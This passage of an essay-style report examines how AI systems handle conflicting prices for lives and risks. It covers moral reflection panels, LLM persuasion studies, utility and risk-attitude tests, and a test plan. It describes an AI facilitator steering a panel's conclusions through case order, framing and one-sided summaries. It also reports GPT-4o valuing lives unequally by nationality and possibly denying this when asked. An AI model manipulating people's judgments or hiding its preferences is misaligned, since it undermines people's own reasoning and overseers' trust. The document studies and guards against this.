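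A panel on pesticides could include applicators, growers and people who only eat the food. Members would write down their judgments, and how sure they were of each, before any discussion. They would then hear the evidence on residues and on what applicators know about the danger, and work through choices like the one between six applicators and four consumers. The panel would report the principles members shared and also the decisions they supported for different reasons. If members still disagreed about how much weight to give imposed risks, the panel should report the range of weights and identify the decisions that depend on it.

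### Objections to the method

Critics such as Richard Brandt argue that making biased judgments coherent does not remove the bias, since a firmly held belief may not be credible and a coherent set of beliefs can still be false. Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium can use evidence against a judgment. For example, someone who learns that people often offer to pay the same amount for small and large reductions in risk has reason to distrust the amount they first offered.

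This reply assumes that people can correct a bias once they know about it. In a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. So telling a panel about framing effects is probably not enough. The organisers need to vary the order and wording of the cases and see whether the answers change.

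People who revise their judgments and principles together can reach different equilibria. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recommends going back to the point where two people diverged and asking whether either would now decide differently. If neither would, he accepts that both positions may be equally justified. That conclusion is reasonable for philosophers, but a regulator can adopt only one rule. It would need a vote, a statute or some other fair procedure to choose, and an AI should not present the chosen rule as the only one that careful people could accept.

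The same applies to groups that do not converge. Discussion may bring people closer together than the simulations suggest, but it may do so because some members give in to pressure. Agreement is better evidence when members can still explain the view they gave up and say what changed their minds.

The method is also slow. In its pure form, it requires people to consider every plausible principle and every argument for each, which nobody can do. Rawls compared his own principles with only a few alternatives, and Brophy recommends aiming for a "good enough" equilibrium and continuing to refine it. A regulator should not leave people exposed to a risk because the discussion is unfinished, and could set a provisional rule with a date for review.

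Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, has called the wide version of reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous", because it can include any criticism of how people reason as one more consideration. Scanlon largely accepts this but points out that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgments correct or worthless before the process begins. A developer who fixed "all deaths count equally" in advance and adjusted everything else to fit would not be using reflective equilibrium.

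### How an AI can steer the outcome

An AI that helps people reflect may choose the cases, their order and their descriptions, and these choices could change what people conclude even if everything the AI says is true. Suppose it first shows a pesticide panel an applicator who read the warning label and took the job for extra pay, and then a child who ate the residue. The panel may well decide to give imposed risks more weight. If the AI instead begins with an applicator and a consumer who have the same cancer, and asks whether one of them matters less, the panel may decide to weigh both people's risks equally and judge the later cases by that principle.

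The selection of cases can matter just as much. The seven-sentence example had two equally good end points. When Beisbart and colleagues replaced one of the five starting judgments with its opposite, only one end point remained. An AI that identified the pivotal case could settle the dispute by wording it so that people answered differently.

Experiments show that language models can change people's moral views by arguing with them. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two chatbots and judged the dilemmas again. One chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Each increased people's inclination towards its own kind of reasoning without significantly reducing their inclination towards the other.

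After the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to weigh consequences. Two weeks later, without further contact with the chatbots, they still differed by 0.53 and 0.73. In a second experiment, the changes carried over to people's views on public policies.

The first experiment did not include a group that talked to a neutral chatbot or to a person, so it cannot show whether a person making the same arguments would have had as much influence. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) has a similar limitation. More than 30% of its participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading a model's counterarguments, but none read a human's. Some of these people may have changed their minds for good reasons. A regulator's worry is that whoever writes the chatbot's instructions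 could decide which way a panel's judgments change.

Randomising the order of dilemmas and checking that answers stay stable would not have caught the effect that Lyu and colleagues found. They had already shuffled the dilemmas for each participant, so a random order does not protect people from one-sided arguments. The changes also lasted for at least two weeks, so a stable answer can still reflect the AI's influence. Organisers need comparison groups that use a different system, or none.

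*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) offers a useful design, although it tests language models rather than people. It pairs cues that push in opposite directions to show whether a model is easier to move one way than the other. Organisers could similarly give one panel an AI that argues for an equal price and another an AI that argues for extra weight on imposed risks. If the panels finish with opposite principles, the members' own judgments did not determine the result.

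An AI can also steer a group when it writes up what they decided. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support wide reflective equilibrium, but warns that they may produce polished reconciliations where people still disagree. For example, the summary "the panel agreed to balance equality with special concern for imposed risks" sounds like a result but leaves open who gets the $60 million.

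| Warning sign | How to check | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The result changes with the order of cases | Give half of the groups the cases in reverse | Treat the question as undecided if the two halves disagree |
| The result changes with the wording | Describe the same case in terms of deaths and in terms of lives saved | Show everyone both descriptions before they decide |
| Most of the cases favour one principle | Ask supporters of each principle to review the list | Let participants add cases, and publish who chose each one |
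| Nearly all revisions move towards the AI's own view | Compare with groups that have a human facilitator or an AI with opposite instructions | Record people's judgments before the AI gives any arguments |
| The summary reports agreement but settles no case | Ask members to apply it to a new choice, separately | Let dissenters write their own account |

Using both orders is already standard practice in research on moral judgment, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes. It takes little effort, but it addresses only the effects of order. The AI's own opinions are also sensitive to presentation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' verdicts depended on how a story was told and how the question was asked, even when the moral conflict stayed the same. An AI facilitator could therefore unintentionally push two panels in different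 directions because a developer had changed the format of its answers.

The most reliable protection is to limit what the AI controls. It could calculate how many cancers each rule would prevent and search for cases where a member's judgments conflict. The members would choose which of those cases to discuss and write the final principle themselves. They would probably leave out some conflicts that the AI rated as important, so it should be allowed to list those publicly, and the panel could explain why it left them out.

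## Testing what a trained model has learned about lives and risk

A developer who has decided how to treat conflicting prices for a life still has to find out what the trained model does. Testers have to infer the model's prices from its choices, much as Van Houtven and Cropper inferred the EPA's prices from its rules.

### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth. Each prompt described the two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world", asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers A and B. They asked a model most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

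They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a close relative of the probit model for the EPA's decisions. An outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

To compare lives, they varied both the country and the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. If the utility of N lives is ln(N) + 2.3 for Japan and ln(N) for the United States, then one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, about the same as ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

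That is roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post about the blogger Arctotherium's use of a similar method on later models, reports that GPT-4o ranked Nigerian lives highest, followed by those of Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life about as much as 20 American lives, and one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

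The wording of the question may explain much of this. The prompt does not specify that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so a model could treat both as news reports. News that someone in a poor country has survived a terminal illness might seem better than the same news from a rich country, because treatment is scarcer in the poor country. When a critic reworded the prompt and repeated the experiment, GPT-4o and its smaller version showed much weaker preferences between countries and between religions.

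Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions into six languages, altered the punctuation, relabelled the options or rephrased the request. But none of these changes removed the ambiguity about what the model was choosing. An exchange rate can also change a lot even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high. In the example above, lowering the Japanese curve by 0.7 would hardly affect the overall ranking of outcomes but would cut the exchange rate from ten to five.

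The rate can also depend on the number of lives, which a single headline figure doesn't show. If the American curve were 1.2 · ln(N), one Japanese life would equal about 7 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives would equal about 315, or about 3 each.

The prompt also doesn't let the model answer "neither". When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. That supports their interpretation, but a model that ignores the options would also average to 50–50. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) is, as its title suggests, about this problem. Testers should therefore report the results for each order separately.

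GPT-4o's answers to one kind of question depended on nationality, which is reason enough for a developer to investigate. This evidence does not establish that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person if it controlled a rescue budget.

### Ladders of better outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices proves little. They tested whether a model's preferences carry over when an outcome gets better or worse. They took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order, and 100 ladders passed.

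The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should be at least as likely to prefer a better version of that outcome. Suppose a ladder describes a cancer treatment that works better at each step, and a model chooses it over a fixed alternative at these rates:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

This sequence passes the monotonicity test because it never falls. If the fifth figure were 0.48, the sequence would fail, because the model would choose the better treatment slightly less often than the previous one. A model's score is the share of its 3,000 sequences that pass.

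| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models, especially the smallest, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning.

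When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two steps of the same ladder side by side, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the ladders. The models got the order wrong only when they compared each step with something else. People do something similar when they set punitive damages for one case at a time.

One small dip fails the whole sequence, so a model can follow the order at most steps and still fail the test often. The average score across all 16 model settings was 59.5%. If dips at different steps were independent, a model with an 8.3% chance of a dip at each of the six steps up would get that score, because 0.917⁶ is about 0.595.

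The test is also lenient in that flat sequences pass. A model that always chose the alternative, however much the treatment improved, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58% of its sequences had a statistically clear trend, the lowest share of any setting. For GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning reduced that share from 86% to 77%, so some of its gain in score may come from sequences that became flat. A flat sequence can be sensible if the alternative is better than every version of the treatment, but it shows little about how the model weighs improvements.

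Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on those about personal freedom. These averages are rough because only four ladders covered life and species and only three covered personal freedom.

The ladders varied how good an outcome was but included no outcomes that differed only in number, so they can't show whether a model, like many people in the 1982 British survey, would pay no more to save more lives. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) come closer by giving six models a published survey about paying for cleaner water. Economic theory predicts that fewer respondents will accept a higher price, and that respondents will pay more for a larger improvement or if they have a higher income. Two older models failed the most basic of these tests at a household income of $75,000. The two newest passed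 every test of theory that the researchers could score, but separate ways of measuring the same value agreed for only one of them. Newer models may therefore respond sensibly to price and quantity and still give two different values for the same thing.

### Caution across different tasks

A model that avoids a risk, like the cautious driver in the simulator, may dislike the risk or may overestimate it. To distinguish the two, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) recorded the perceived risk and the decision separately in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*.

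The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed treatment, and dividing money among investments. In the medical task, underestimating the urgency carried a larger penalty than overestimating it. In each task, the models and people rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest.

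The researchers then estimated E(x), the average decision at each level of perceived danger x, with x rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score for risk attitude is the area under this curve:

∫₀¹ E(x) dx

A model that always made category 2 decisions would score 2. A model whose decisions fell in a straight line from category 5 when it rated the danger as zero to category 1 when it rated the danger highest would score 3. Two models can rate the danger of the same wind differently and still have the same score, provided they make the same decisions at the same danger rating.

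Five of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task was only weakly related to the order in the other two. How sharply the models reacted to an increase in danger was less consistent across tasks.

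The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on many people's feedback pushes models towards an average attitude. That is plausible, but six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups came from the same distribution. Also, a danger rating from 0 to 100 is not a probability, so a cautious model may give the same odds a higher rating, and part of its caution would then count as belief about the odds.

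Models that imitate particular people can overstate how cautious those people are. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked them to predict how those people had chosen between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the respondents had shown. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. A regulator that used such a model in place of a survey would probably overestimate how much the public dislikes gambles.

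### What alignment training does to caution

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this training can change how much risk the models take. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 models and found that models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, though the relationship was weak. They then trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers and tested those models again.

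The change was largest for Mistral 7B, which had the least safety training to begin with. In one task, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the amount bet. Before the training it bet $5.65 on average, and afterwards it bet $1.05. With $100 to bet, the average fell from $58.75 to $0.

Whether this was excessive caution depends on how the model understood the bet. If it would get its stake back along with the winnings, each dollar bet would gain about 16 cents on average. If the winnings included the stake, each dollar would lose about 18 cents on average, and refusing would be wise. But the training had a similar effect in a task without this ambiguity, where the model chose among six gambles with stated average payoffs. Before the training, its typical choice paid either 16 or 52. Afterwards, it chose the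 gamble that paid either 24 or 36, which had a smaller spread but an average payoff 4 units lower.

Telling a model to love risk did not reliably reverse the effect. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the original model this instruction, it bet $8.16 of its $10, but the model trained on all three qualities still bet nothing. A model trained only to be harmless followed the instruction and bet $9.00. If an assistant is supposed to copy its user's attitude to risk, developers therefore need to test whether it can do so.

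The training also changed the model's forecasts. The researchers had it read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether each company would increase or cut its investment. The average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001. Future investment is a matter of fact, so a change in attitude should not have affected the forecast. A safety agency would face the same problem if alignment training changed a model's estimate of how many cancers a substance causes as well as its advice.

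Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in willingness to take risks. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. The researchers asked each model hundreds of questions, but they had only five changes in ethics scores to compare, and Mistral's was by far the largest. GPT-4o's score barely changed because it already answered more than 90% of the ethics questions correctly. Training also made Mistral's answers much more negative on a test of sentiment, which could account for some of its caution.

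None of these tasks involved deaths, and being cautious about money doesn't necessarily make a model more protective of life. A model that is strongly averse to losing money might reject an expensive safety measure that a less averse model would approve.

Training can also target a model's values directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A larger Llama model played six citizens for each question, using profiles from census data. The experiment shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target, but it did not test whether real citizens would endorse that target.

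### Why stable caution can coexist with unstable prices

These studies measured different things, although they seem to disagree about whether models have consistent values. Mazeika and colleagues measured how well one set of utilities predicts a model's choices overall, Ajayi and colleagues looked for reversals between neighbouring steps, and Sun and colleagues compared models with each other.

Suppose model A would pay up to $20 million to prevent a road death, and up to $60 million or $30 million to prevent a cancer death, depending on the wording. Model B would pay up to $5 million for the road death, and $15 million or $10 million for the cancer death. A would pay more than B in every case, so a test that only ranks the two models would show no instability, even though the change in wording doubles A's price for preventing a cancer death and raises B's by half.

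*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) inferred how models rank 16 values, such as privacy and care, from their choices in thousands of dilemmas. More reasoning hardly changed the rankings. It could still have raised GPT-5.4's monotonicity scores by preventing slips in comparing similar outcomes, without changing which values the model ranks highest.

Developers should therefore not treat a good result on one of these tests as evidence that a model would do well on another. A hospital that wants an AI with a steady level of caution needs something like the triage task, while a regulator that wants equal treatment of equal risks needs to know the prices.

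### A test plan

A tester can start with a single decision: an agency may require a measure that costs C million dollars and prevents one expected death, or leave the rules alone. The tester varies the cost from, say, $1 million to $500 million, repeats each question in both orders, and fits

P(require) = σ(k · (ln V − ln C))

where σ is the S-shaped curve used in reward models and k measures how sharply the answers change with cost. V is the implied price, at which the model requires the measure half the time. If it does so 80% of the time at $10 million and 20% of the time at $40 million, V is $20 million.

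Two checks come before estimating the model's price per death prevented. The model should require the measure less often as the cost rises, because otherwise there is no price to estimate. It should also accept about twice the total cost when the measure prevents twice as many deaths. If it doesn't, its price per death prevented varies with the size of the programme.

The tester then changes one feature at a time and divides the new price by the old one. The changes should include whether people chose the risk, who the victims are, whether the text speaks of deaths prevented or lives saved, and which option comes first. People should answer the same questions twice, before and after they see how many other lives each answer would cost. Their answers should be new, because a model may have read the published surveys. These figures are invented to show how to read the results:

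| Change to the question | People at first | People after seeing the consequences | Model | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is imposed instead of chosen | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Erased value |
| Text says "deaths prevented" instead of "lives saved" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Copied bias |
| Victims live in Ohio instead of Texas | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Arbitrary price |
| "Require the measure" comes first instead of second | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Arbitrary price |
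| Death is from cancer instead of a sudden accident | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Agreement |

A value has been erased if people still defend a difference after seeing its consequences but the model ignores it. The developer may have chosen equal prices on purpose, and if so, it should say so. A bias has been copied if the model reproduces a difference that people show at first but drop on reflection. GPT-4o may have copied a bias about delay, since its choices between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later fit the hyperbolic curve that describes human impatience. A price is arbitrary if it depends on something that neither people nor the developer would defend.

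An average can hide disagreement among people, so the tester should also report the spread of their answers. Each ratio needs a margin of error, because a model's ratio of 1.3 means little if repeating the test gives anything from 0.8 to 2.

Tests should also vary the language and currency. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice rates by about 20 percentage points on average. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, changing Hong Kong dollars to US dollars made some estimates more extreme and others less so, but the overall results were similar.

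A tester can also use the EPA's decisions on the 31 asbestos products with complete figures, presenting each product once by name and once as an unnamed substance with the same figures. If the implied price is near $49 million per case when the text mentions asbestos and much lower when it doesn't, the model has probably copied the agency's record. If its answers to the unnamed versions still split the way the agency's did on transmission components and packing, the tester should look at how the model handles very small sums.

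Asking a model about its principles can't replace these tests. Chiu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 values when asked which mattered more, but first when they had to choose what to do. Even a survey of choices may not predict what an AI does at work, so the tester should also give the model a budget, a list of measures and the authority to pick among them in a simulation, then calculate the price its spending implies.

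The results apply only to the version tested. Ouyang and colleagues found large differences in risk-taking between models from the same family. They warn that an unannounced update could change a model's attitude to risk after a company has built its procedures around the old one. An agency that relies on a model should repeat the test before it accepts an update.
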